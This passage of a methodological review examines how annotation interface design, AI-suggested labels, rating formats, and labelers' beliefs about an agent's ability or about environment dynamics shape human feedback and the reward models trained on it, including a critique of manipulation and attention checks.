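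The study also found a contrast effect. People labeled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet and 33% of the time after a more hateful one. This 18-percentage-point gap is the largest effect in this line of work, but it comes from very few tweets, and Beck describes it as initial evidence.

### Three thousand tweets, five screens

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to test whether such differences carry over to models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and labeled up to 50 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Under every design, the researchers collected three labels for hatefulness and three for offensiveness on each of 3,000 tweets, so all five datasets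 cover the same tweets.

The table shows how often people applied each label and the balanced accuracy of models trained on each dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on flagged tweets and its accuracy on unflagged ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Screen design | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
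| Each tweet: hate, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Putting the hate speech and offensive language labels on one screen produced the fewest of each. Compared with the design that asked about hate speech and then offensive language for each tweet, it lowered offensive labels by 7.2 points and hate labels by 2.8. Satisficing predicts this, because the hate speech button came first and a labeler in a hurry could tick it and move on. Kern and colleagues point out that seeing both categories at once may also lead people to exaggerate the distinction between them. They say in retrospect that they should have reversed the buttons for some labelers, which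 would have tested the first explanation.

Order also mattered. When people labeled all their tweets for one category before starting on the other, they used each label less often in the second round, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. The researchers suspect fatigue. In the second study in Beck's dissertation, people also became slightly less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive the more tweets they had labeled. Habituation would produce much the same pattern, because someone who has just read 50 unpleasant tweets may be less shocked by the next one.

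In the larger experiment, asking about hate speech second lowered hate labels for individual tweets by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the first study. Everybody in the larger experiment answered both questions regardless of their first answer, so no answer saved any work. We would expect this smaller effect if people in the first study had been avoiding the extra question, but the two studies used different tweets, which could also explain the difference.

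How precise are these differences? That depends again on how closely one person's labels resemble each other. Eckman and colleagues found that differences between labelers explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same holds here, with about 49 tweets per person, the design effect is

1 + 48 × 0.03 = 2.4

and the 95% interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from about 5 to 9 points. For the 4.6-point difference it runs from about 2 to 7, and for the 1.4-point difference from about −1 to 3. The two larger effects are therefore solid, while the smallest could be chance. Kern and colleagues do report the smallest as highly significant (t = 5.93), using tests that allow for clustering. That is hard to square with the percentages, since even treating all the labels as independent gives a t of only about 2.1. Comparing the same tweets across designs would remove some noise, but hardly enough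 to make up the difference.

### What the models learned

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model widely used for classifying text, separately on each dataset, and tested every model on labels from all five designs. The best and worst models differed by 3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. No design was best overall. Asking about offensive language first for each tweet produced the most accurate model for offensive language but the least accurate for hate speech.

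The models' predictions are more informative than their accuracy. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They first compared the majority labels that each tweet received under the different designs. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the screen, because a different group of three people labeled the tweet under each design. The majority labels from two such groups would often differ even if everyone saw identical screens, and the researchers do not report how often.

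Training averaged out much of this disagreement. For hate speech, alpha between the models' predictions was 0.75 to 0.84, well above the agreement between the labels. For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate screens agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. So the single screen seems to have changed its model's predictions of offensive language by more than noise would, while the differences among the other four designs had little effect on them.

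No model consistently did best on labels from its own screen design, as each should have if the designs had taught the models different ideas of what counts as offensive. Some sets of labels were harder for every model to predict. The researchers averaged results over ten training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not of chance in which labelers worked under each design.

Kern and colleagues recommend varying the screen design within a project so that neither the training nor the test data depends on one design. Beck recommends random item order for similar reasons. He notes that this conflicts with active learning, in which the model selects the next item for people to label, because a model that selects one borderline case after another also determines what each case is compared with.

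### Checking an AI's answers

Developers increasingly have an AI system propose a label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. This saves time, but the suggestion can anchor the person's judgment. Beck cites earlier work in which people accepted suggested labels too readily. He adds that some studies may have missed this problem because they measured quality by how often labelers agreed with each other, and people who all follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong.

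*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes people catch or miss such errors. In the study, 2,784 people from Prolific each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted from it by an AI, and people judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they could decide where the errors went. Experts had already established the right answers.

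Chance decided three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. Their regressions treated each person, not each label, as the unit, which avoids the main statistical problem of the delivery game experiments.

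People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right figure, as satisficing predicts. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it (p = 0.028), and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent. The requirement mainly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, so whether it is harmful, as the abstract presents it, depends on which mistake is worse.

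The first three suggestions had no detectable effect on how people treated the other seven. The groups were large enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about two points, so this is reasonably good evidence that a few early errors don't affect how much people trust later suggestions in a short task. The bonus made no meaningful difference either.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of the treatments. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped or invented digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and a bonus can't help much with errors people don't know how to recognize. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

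None of this measures anchoring on the suggestions themselves, because the study had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion on the screen. The researchers list this as a limitation. The closest comparison is the display experiment in the delivery game, but the numbers on that screen were always accurate, so it was sensible to follow them.

Beck and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding about attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants filled in a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. But the experiment did not randomize these attitudes, and skeptical people may also be more careful or better with tables.

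The design also favored skeptics. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 57% and a person who accepted everything 43%. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, those scores would be 10% and 90%, and the skeptics' habit of rejecting correct figures would lower their scores much more.

There is no comparable randomized evidence on images. Beck's dissertation includes a study of satellite photographs, but it compares the cost and quality of human and automated labeling, not different labeling screens. Kern and colleagues say they have not shown their effects for images or video.

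### Ratings and comparisons

The study closest to RLHF is *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). It used 720 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, from a dataset that the AI developer Anthropic had collected for RLHF. In one format, labelers rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. Developers generally prefer comparisons because they consider them more reliable.

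All 33 labelers, students on a graduate computer science course, used both formats rather than being randomly assigned to one. They labeled the same prompts in each format, at different times and with the items reshuffled. Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report randomizing which format came first, so practice, fatigue or memory of the earlier session could account for part of any difference.

Comparisons were about as reliable as ratings. Two students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time, versus 54% when the researchers derived the verdicts from separate ratings. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

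Students' comparisons of two answers matched their own ratings 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, a student had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in 12% the student's preference reversed between formats. For a developer who trains on winners and losers, these reversals matter most because the winner depended on the format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. Their data can't establish this, because they never had students repeat the same format. If students who compared the same answers twice would also contradict themselves 12% of the time, the change of format would explain none of the contradictions. Their finding that the two formats produced disagreement on different prompts has a similar problem. With only two labelers per prompt, much of the disagreement on any one prompt is due to chance, so it might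 well have fallen on different prompts even if the format had stayed the same.

They did not train a reward model on either set of labels.

### From labels to preferences

An effect on hate speech labels may not carry over to preferences. To label a single tweet, a person needs a threshold for what counts as offensive, and the 7-point drop on the single screen may mean only that this threshold rose. She doesn't need a threshold to choose the less offensive of two answers, so her choice could be the same on either screen. The effects of fatigue and of contrast with earlier items may also partly cancel out in a comparison if they affect both answers equally.

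Other effects would not cancel out. A suggested winner favors one answer. If people behave as they did with the emissions tables, requiring a written explanation for a tie but not for a preference should produce fewer ties. The wording of the question can change which quality people compare. People may also favor the answer shown first, although developers can balance this out by randomizing the order. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they also rated the first answers higher when they saw them alone, so quality probably explains the gap.

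These studies therefore don't test whether the screen labelers see changes the trained chatbot. None of them randomly assigned people to different screens for comparing chatbot answers, trained a reward model on each set of comparisons, and then tuned a chatbot with each reward model. Kern and colleagues came closest, but they only trained models to predict labels and did not train a second model to score well against those models. Existing data are little help because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two judgments of an output by the same person and lack variations in wording.

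## Do labelers' beliefs about the AI agent's ability change their preferences?

Two labelers who see the same question and want the same outcome can still choose differently because one trusts the agent more. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) built a preference model that accounts for this and tested it in a randomized experiment with driving videos.

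### A short road along a cliff

Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Labelers who want the car to arrive quickly and intact have reason to prefer the short road if they think the car drives well, and the longer one if they think it might go over the edge.

The usual preference models have no place for this difference. Partial return counts only the reward inside the segment, and regret takes it for granted that the car could drive perfectly from then on. The belief-based model uses the return that the labeler expects given what she thinks the agent can do. Let Q_B(s, a) be the return she expects if the agent takes action a in state s and afterwards behaves as she believes it will. When she compares two actions, a and b, from the same state, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

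P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q_B(s, a) − Q_B(s, b)))

If she believes that the agent is perfect, Q_B equals Q* and the model predicts the same choice as regret does.

An invented example shows how much the belief can matter. Suppose the short road saves time worth 2 and a fall costs 100. A labeler who puts the chance of a fall at 1% expects the short road to be better by 2 − 1 = 1, and under the formula she chooses it 73% of the time. If she puts the chance at 3%, she expects it to be worse by 1 and chooses it 27% of the time. An algorithm that assumes she expects perfect driving would explain the 27% by giving the short road a reward 1 lower than the long road's. For a perfect driver the short road is 2 better, so the algorithm infers a 3-point dislike of cliff roads that she doesn't have.

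Marklund and Van Roy's model also allows a labeler's expectations about the future to be wrong. The belief-based model adds a specific source of error, her opinion of the agent. This differs from an error about the dynamics, although a single clip may not show whether the agent or the dynamics caused an outcome. For example, a car that slides off a road may have a bad driver, which training changes, or may be on ice, which training does not change.

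Like the regret model, this model matters for agents that drive, browse or write software over many steps, where a segment may show only the beginning of a plan. It makes little difference in ordinary chatbot training, where no later behavior follows the answer.

### What should a labeler believe?

It is tempting to answer that labelers should assume a perfect agent, since perfection is what the developer is after. Dandekar and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong advice, and that labelers' beliefs should match what the agent is really capable of. They also prove a limit on the damage when beliefs and ability come apart. The trained agent loses at most

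δ / (1 − γ)

in return, compared with an agent trained on the preferences of someone with ideal beliefs. Here δ measures the mismatch between the labeler's beliefs and the ideal ones. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step one has to wait for it.

When the agent acts on the labeler's beliefs, a single decision can lose at most some amount δ, measured by the ideal beliefs. If the agent makes only its first decision this way and then behaves ideally, it loses at most δ. Making the second decision this way too adds a discounted loss of at most γδ, and the third adds at most γ²δ. The total loss is therefore at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.5/0.05 = 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same δ, it can lose up to 50, because mistakes far in the future count for more.

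In this argument, a labeler's mistaken belief does harm only if it leads them to rank a worse option above a better one. A belief that raises the value of every option equally doesn't change the ranking.

The argument holds only if the labels follow from the labeler's beliefs without noise, though Dandekar and colleagues derive a separate bound for noisy preferences. There must also be enough comparisons to determine what the agent should do in every state, and the agent must then do it. Even under these conditions, the bound describes a worst case, in which the agent makes the worst possible mistake at every step. In the cliff example, suppose the car's true chance of falling is 1% and the labeler's exaggerated fear leads it to take the long road. The car loses 1, once, whereas the bound with γ = 0.95 is 20.

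They then tested the advice in grid worlds with simulated labelers, where they could set both the agent's ability and the labeler's beliefs about it. The labels often led to worse policies when the labelers assumed an optimal agent than when their beliefs were closer to the agent's true ability.

The small grid from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose the ground is firm, but the robot stumbles into the hole with probability p whenever it crosses the center square. The straight route is then worth 6 − 108p on average and the detour is still worth 4, so the detour is better once p exceeds about 1.9%. If the robot stumbles 10% of the time, the straight route is worth −4.8, but a labeler who thinks the robot never stumbles will still recommend it. If the robot follows her advice, it does 8.8 worse per trip on average than if it took the detour. A labeler who makes the opposite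 mistake, and thinks a perfect robot stumbles 10% of the time, will recommend the detour, which is worth only 2 less than the straight route. So when failures are severe, overestimating the agent does more harm than underestimating it.

This harm arises only if the robot follows her advice. If the algorithm learned only that holes are bad and each move carries a penalty of 1, the robot would discover by falling that the straight route is a bad one for it. The harm occurs because the labels mix what the labeler wants with her forecast of what the robot will do, and the algorithm cannot separate the two.

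### Three groups and two videos

All of this assumes that people's opinions of an agent affect their labels, which Dandekar and colleagues tested with human participants. They randomly assigned each participant to first see a video of safe driving, a video of a crash, or no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of driving clips. Of the 259 participants, 146 remained after the researchers filtered the data for quality, and they then cut each group to 46.

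Preferences differed across the three groups in an overall test (p = 0.033). The safe-driving group differed from the crash group (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Without ties, a delta of 0.31 means the person from the higher-scoring group scores higher about 65.5% of the time. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.56, conventionally a medium effect.

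The statistics are more reliable here than in the delivery game experiments. With 46 people in each group, a delta of 0.31 should give a p-value of about 0.01, close to the published 0.015. The test seems to have treated each person as an independent unit, because treating each label as one would have made the p-value many orders of magnitude smaller. Multiplying 0.015 by three, a strict correction for the three possible pairs of groups, gives 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A rough 95% interval for the delta runs from 0.07 to 0.55, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to large.

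Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. This limits what a developer can take from the study, because labelers normally start work without having watched a video of crashes or flawless driving, so the no-video group resembles them most. The videos may still have had an effect compared with no video. If the no-video group's true average lay halfway between the other two, the effect size in each comparison with it would be about d = 0.28, and with 46 people per group, such a comparison would be significant only about one time in four. It's also unclear from the study whether the safe video raised people's trust, the crash video lowered it, or both.

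### Did the videos change what people believed?

The experimenters could randomly assign videos but not beliefs. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* separates the effect of a manipulation from the effect of the internal state it is supposed to produce. Comparing the groups as assigned gives the effect of the video. To draw any conclusion about the effect of beliefs, researchers need some evidence that the video changed them.

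A manipulation check provides that sign by measuring the belief or state that the treatment was meant to change and comparing it between groups. Dandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 with a fixed prompt to score free-text answers. They concluded that simple interventions can influence beliefs about an agent's ability.

Free text has an advantage over a seven-point scale for rating the car's competence. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) point out in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that people can tell from a rating scale what the experimenter is interested in, but when they write a few sentences, they generally don't know what anyone will look for in them. Scoring the text with a model is also quick and repeatable.

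But scores of written answers may partly measure memory of the video rather than belief about the agent. Someone who has just watched a crash will probably mention it, and a scorer may read "it drove into another car" as a low opinion of the agent, when the writer is only reporting what happened and might consider it a freak event. One could check for this by removing all descriptions of events from the answers before scoring them, or by asking people to predict how the car would handle a road they have not seen.

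### Distrust of the car, or fear of accidents?

Even a perfect measure of belief would not rule out another explanation. A crash video may lower people's opinion of this car, but it may also remind them how terrible crashes are. Suppose a labeler thinks the cliff road carries a 1% risk of a fall, so that its expected advantage is 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a video raises her estimate of the risk to 3%, the advantage drops to 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1. If the video instead triples how bad a fall seems to her, from 100 to 300, the advantage drops to 2 − 0.01 × 300 = −1. Her labels would therefore be the same whether the video changed her belief about the agent or changed what she cares about, or at least what is uppermost in her mind.

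The manipulation check doesn't show which of these explains the result, because the video could have done both. Harold Sigall and Judson Mills made the general argument in 1998, and *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates it. Passing a check adds nothing if there is no rival explanation, and it can't rule out a rival that does exist, since the treatment may have changed both the measured state and another one, and either could have produced the result. Failing a check isn't decisive either, because the measure may be poor.

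The same goes for participants' willingness to ride in the car, which Dandekar and colleagues also broke down by group. A participant may decline a ride because she distrusts this driver or because she has just been put off cars in general.

It would help to measure fear of accidents directly. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, describe checks that a treatment changed the intended state and not related ones. Here that would mean asking labelers about their anxiety and how serious they think accidents are, as well as about the car. Adding a fourth group would be more convincing. This group would watch an equally severe crash with a human at the wheel, then label the same clips. If their labels shifted as much as the crash group's, fear of accidents would be the better explanation, but if only the agent's crash shifted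 labels, beliefs about the agent would be. The researchers could also tell labelers that a different system drove the cars in half the clips, because distrust of the first agent should fade for those clips and a general fear of crashes should not.

This distinction matters to developers because labels collected after the crash video are better if the video corrected a mistaken belief about the agent. If it instead made people weigh accidents more heavily for half an hour, the reward model will learn that temporary change as if it were a lasting preference.

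### Are the checks worth having?

Psychologists disagree about whether an experiment needs a manipulation check, and many sound more certain than the argument supports. Fayant and colleagues asked 101 researchers at a conference in 2016 to review a short description of an experiment. The descriptions were identical except that half included a successful manipulation check. Of the researchers whose version had no check, 71% said that adding one would justify the experiment's conclusion, but only 40% of those whose version had one said that it did. About 78% of the whole sample still considered a check necessary in a well-designed experiment.

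Hauser and colleagues raise a different objection, that asking people about their state can change the state or its effects. They cite research in which making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life in general, unless the researchers then asked about their feelings before measuring their satisfaction, apparently because the question led people to connect the sadness with its actual cause. In another case, finding a memory task easy or hard affected later judgments only if people had first rated its difficulty. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers in five journals from 2015 and early 2016 and found checks in a third of them. In 88% of the papers with checks, the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure, so nobody could tell whether it had altered the results.

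This could happen with the driving videos. A person who watches a crash and goes straight on to the clips may not think about the driver's competence. If she is asked to write about the car first, she may form a view of its competence and apply it to the clips. The experiment would then show that beliefs about ability affect the labels of people who have just been prompted to form such beliefs. Moving the question to the end avoids this but creates the opposite problem, because people may infer their beliefs from the choices they have just made. For example, someone who has picked the cautious clip twelve times may conclude that she doesn't trust the car.

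Kane and Barabas (2018) found less cause for concern in *No Harm in Checking*. They repeated several published experiments, placing a factual question about the material either just before or just after the outcome measure. They found little evidence that asking it first distorted the effects, and no evidence that asking it afterwards made people worse at answering. They recommend placing it right after the outcome measure. However, they asked what a text had contained, whereas the examples in Hauser and colleagues concern feelings. Recalling that a car crashed seems unlikely to change people's opinions much, but writing down what they think of the driver might.

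Later papers disagree about the value of manipulation checks. *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* defends them as a way to test the premises of a hypothesis test, and criticizes reformers of psychology for focusing on significance testing while neglecting research design. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) argues that the checks are at best uninformative about causes and may lead researchers to settle for weaker tests. It recommends examining whether a manipulation changes only one thing.

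For experiments on labelers, the critics seem right that such checks do little to explain the results. The check in the driving study adds little support to the claim that beliefs about the agent's ability caused the shift in labels. It has a more modest use for a developer who wants to inform labelers about an agent, because only a measure of belief can show whether a short video changes what they believe. The check would also have been useful if the labels had not changed, because it could have shown whether people had taken in the video at all.

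Researchers can reduce the risk of interference in simple ways. They can run the check in a pilot study with other people, which is the option Hauser and colleagues favor. Or they can randomize the check, so that half of each video group writes about the car before labeling and half goes straight to the clips. If the videos have the same effect on both halves, the check did not interfere. This takes more participants, and with 46 people per group the study could have detected only a very large difference between the halves.

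### Attention checks

A randomly assigned video has no effect on participants who leave it playing in another tab, so researchers add attention checks, which are items that anyone reading carefully will get right. In a well-known version described by Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, a question appears to ask which sports the participant plays, but a long paragraph above the options contains an instruction to ignore them and click somewhere else. More than 30% of participants in the original study ticked a sport. The treatment affected only those who passed the check, presumably because those who missed the instruction had also missed the treatment.

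A person's attention varies, so a single attention check is a poor measure of how attentive they are. In a survey with four checks, passing one correlated with passing another at only 0.38 to 0.46. Checks can also make people more careful, as people who had seen one took longer over later reasoning problems and answered them more reflectively. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* tested whether this extra care also weakens the effects of earlier survey questions on later ones, and found that it did not. An attention check before the driving clips might make people study them more closely than a paid labeler would, but there is no strong reason to think it would cancel the effect of a video.

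How researchers treat participants who fail matters more. The filters in the driving study removed 113 of 259 people, or 44%. They reduce noise, because someone who wasn't paying attention can't have learned anything about the car, and an answer given without confidence may be just a guess. Developers do something similar when they hire only contractors who pass a screening test, or when they drop pairs that a labeler says she can't compare.

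In a randomized experiment, though, the timing of an attention check matters. If the check comes before the treatment video, researchers can safely drop people who fail it, because the video cannot have influenced who failed. The result then applies to attentive people, and chance still decides which of them see the crash. If the check comes after the video, or if researchers filter by how confident people felt about the clips, the video may have influenced who stays in the sample.

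### How a filter can create an effect

Suppose 100 people watch the crash video and 100 watch the safe one. Half of each group are nervous about cars and half are relaxed. Suppose also that the videos have no effect on anyone's choices, and that nervous people choose the faster of two clips 30% of the time and relaxed people 60%.

The videos do affect people's confidence, which is higher when the video matches their temperament. After the crash video, 90% of nervous people and 50% of relaxed people are confident enough to pass the filter. After the safe video, these percentages are reversed.

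| | Crash video | Safe video |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous people kept, out of 50 | 45 | 25 |
| Relaxed people kept, out of 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Total kept, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Faster clip chosen, everyone | 45% | 45% |
| Faster clip chosen, people kept | 41% | 49% |

The filter alone produced a gap of almost 9 percentage points. Each group lost 30 people, so an analyst who checked only the dropout rates would see no problem. Removing unconfident answers but keeping the people would have the same effect, because nervous and relaxed people would then contribute different numbers of answers in each group.

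*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows how large such distortions can be in real data. In the experiment, 1,234 online participants read a short biography of a state judge. Half of the biographies included a sentence saying that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Among participants who placed themselves close to the judge politically, the same sentence appeared to *raise* support by 0.26. This reversal arose because the sentence made her look more conservative, so the participants who still felt close to her after reading it were themselves more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 had selected participants or adjusted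 for a variable in a way that risks this bias.

Filtering on the manipulation check would be even riskier, because it selects people by the belief being studied. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, gave people an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then asked which one it had described. The answers partly reflected what people already thought about the economy, so dropping those who answered wrongly left a larger share of pessimists in the decline group and of optimists in the prosperity group. The filtered data then supported a hypothesis that was probably false. People also hold opinions on self-driving cars, so a researcher who kept only those whose written answers matched their video would be comparing a group with a larger share of skeptics to one with a larger share of enthusiasts.

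The driving study's group sizes give some reassurance that filtering did not badly distort its results. If the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, the other two had 100 people between them before the cut, and no group can have had more than 54. In that case, the filters did not remove far more people from one group than from another, whereas they did in the delivery game's training experiment. But filtering could still have produced a false effect, as it does in the invented example, where the groups' losses are exactly equal.

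The effect could be much smaller among everyone assigned a video than among those who passed the filters. If 56% of each group passed, then only about 32% of the possible pairs of people, one from each video group, consist of two who passed. If the other pairs would have shown no difference on balance, the delta among everyone assigned a video would be 0.32 × 0.31, or about 0.10, which a study of this size could not distinguish from zero. That would matter to a developer who plans to show the video to a whole workforce, though not necessarily to someone who wants to know how attentive people respond. An analysis of all 259 people, reported alongside the filtered one and with the number that each filter removed from each group, would largely settle whether the effect depends on the filters.

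Researchers are usually advised to measure attention before the treatment, which works well here because a question about sports doesn't make people think about cars. It works less well for measuring trust in self-driving cars, which researchers might want to do to compare skeptics with enthusiasts. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this dilemma, in which asking first may change how people react to the treatment and asking afterwards lets the treatment affect the answer. Asking in a separate survey some days earlier, as Beck and colleagues did with attitudes to AI, reduces both problems.

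### Calibrating labelers without misleading them

If labelers' opinions of an agent affect their labels, a developer can influence the labels by changing those opinions. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating labelers, which brings their beliefs closer to what the agent can really do, from manipulating them, which gives them whatever beliefs, true or false, will produce the labels the developer wants. The theory supports only calibration, since the bound shrinks as beliefs approach the ideal ones.

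By this standard, neither video is a good model for practice. People can learn very little about how often the car crashes from one clip, whether it shows a crash or safe driving. In the cliff example, the answer depends on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, which no single video can convey. To calibrate labelers, a developer would have to show them a representative sample of the agent's behavior or give them its failure rate. Nobody has yet tested whether labelers who receive this information give labels that train a better agent. The driving study measured only labels, and the evidence about trained policies comes from simulated labelers.

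The agent's ability also changes during training, so labelers need a forecast of how well it will drive once training is over, which the developer may not have either. An agent early in training is clumsy, and a representative sample of its driving will make labelers cautious. If they steer it away from cliff roads, it gets little practice on them and may remain bad at something it could have learned. Labelers who are told to imagine the finished agent may make the opposite mistake and recommend roads that it will never master.

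## Do labelers' beliefs about how the world works change their feedback?

A labeler can judge a driver's skill correctly and still be wrong about the road. Most reward-learning algorithms don't account for this error, because they interpret feedback as if the labeler knew the true dynamics. Shaheen and colleagues call this the matched-dynamics assumption and tested it in a randomized experiment with 211 people.

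Economists often make the same assumption when they infer what people want from a series of choices. They call it "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields). The assumption is convenient because researchers can estimate the real probabilities from what happens, then use those estimates as people's beliefs when they infer the rewards.

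### How a false fear becomes a taste for long routes

In the small grid from the first section, the ground is firm, so the straight route is worth 6 and the detour 4. A labeler who wrongly believes that a robot on the center square slides into the hole one time in three values the straight route at −30. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that, with a gap of 34 points, she will choose the detour practically every time. The algorithm's model rules out sliding, so the algorithm has to explain her choices with rewards alone.

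The algorithm's mistake depends on which rewards it can adjust. If the only unknown is the reward for each move, the detour's two extra moves have to account for all 34 points. The algorithm then infers that she values each move at 17 points, and a robot trained on this reward would put off reaching the goal as long as possible. If the only unknown is the reward for squares beside holes, the algorithm infers that this reward is −36 points. A robot trained on that reward does fairly well on the small grid, where it takes the detour and loses 2 points a trip. But if the only way to the goal ran past a hole, it would never set out, because the goal is worth only 10 points.

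Hong and colleagues simulated people with this kind of false belief in three grid worlds. The agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, which the simulated people underestimated. The more they underestimated it, the larger the error in the inferred reward, but this error grew faster in some grids than in others. It tracked the change in the simulated people's behavior more closely than the error in their beliefs. Estimating the harm from false beliefs therefore requires knowing how much they change real people's feedback.

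### A robot with an umbrella

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to observe the problem in people. Mechanical Turk workers rated the behavior of a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could use an umbrella to stay dry but might then spill the coffee. Some workers saw a humanoid robot and others saw a mobile robot, and 12 workers remained in each group after quality checks.

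Before seeing either robot at work, people rated the humanoid as more likely to spill than the mobile robot (3.58 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83). The robot's appearance seems to have changed both what people believed and what they wanted, so either could explain a difference in their ratings of its behavior. To isolate the effect of beliefs, an experimenter has to change them without changing what people want.

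### Planning a walk for an elf

Shaheen and colleagues had participants, mostly university students, help a character named Elfie the Elf plan a route to a cookie. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 squares with 12 to 25 holes, which the instructions called cliffs.

In the first stage, everyone saw pictures of two landscapes, one with dry grass and the other with ice and snow, and were then randomly assigned to play in one of them. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each of two routes on the same map, one along a cliff edge and one well away from it. They also drew routes of their own. The researchers used the ratings and drawn routes as baselines to remove some of the variation between people from the later comparison.

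The second stage began with the announcement "We have received more information!" Half the participants in each landscape then read that the ground was stable and that cliff edges were "completely safe". The other half read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped toward the cliffs. Neither text gave a probability, and both said that squares away from the cliffs were always safe.

Participants then rated the two plans again and played three games in random order, each with a practice map and five scored rounds:

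- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one planned for firm ground and one for slippery ground, with some random variation in each.
- In the correction game, they changed a planned route by dragging points on it.
- In the off-switch game, they stopped a planned route by placing an obstacle on it, and a computer planned the rest again from that point. They could do this up to five times per map.

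In the correction and off-switch games, three of the five starting routes, such as one along the cliff edges on ice, conflicted with the landscape, so people could not get a sensible-looking score by accepting every plan.

The researchers excluded anyone who failed a set of comprehension questions three times. The questions came before the second text, so this exclusion could not bias the comparison between the two texts. They also replaced people who dropped out, but don't report how many did or at what stage. If more people dropped out after reading about slippery ground than after reading the other text, the two groups might no longer have been comparable.

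### Why nobody saw Elfie walk

Participants never saw Elfie move after the introductory pictures, and the researchers told them in advance that their task was only to plan. If participants had seen her walk along a cliff edge and arrive safely, those who had read that the ground was slippery would have had reason to doubt it, and the two groups' beliefs would have become more alike during the games.

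Watching an agent can also affect feedback by leading people to judge its behavior against what it did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog whose behavior the researchers had programmed in advance. They tended to give a step positive feedback if the dog had behaved badly before, and negative feedback for the same step otherwise. Showing Elfie's walks could have had a similar effect by making each walk a standard for judging the next.

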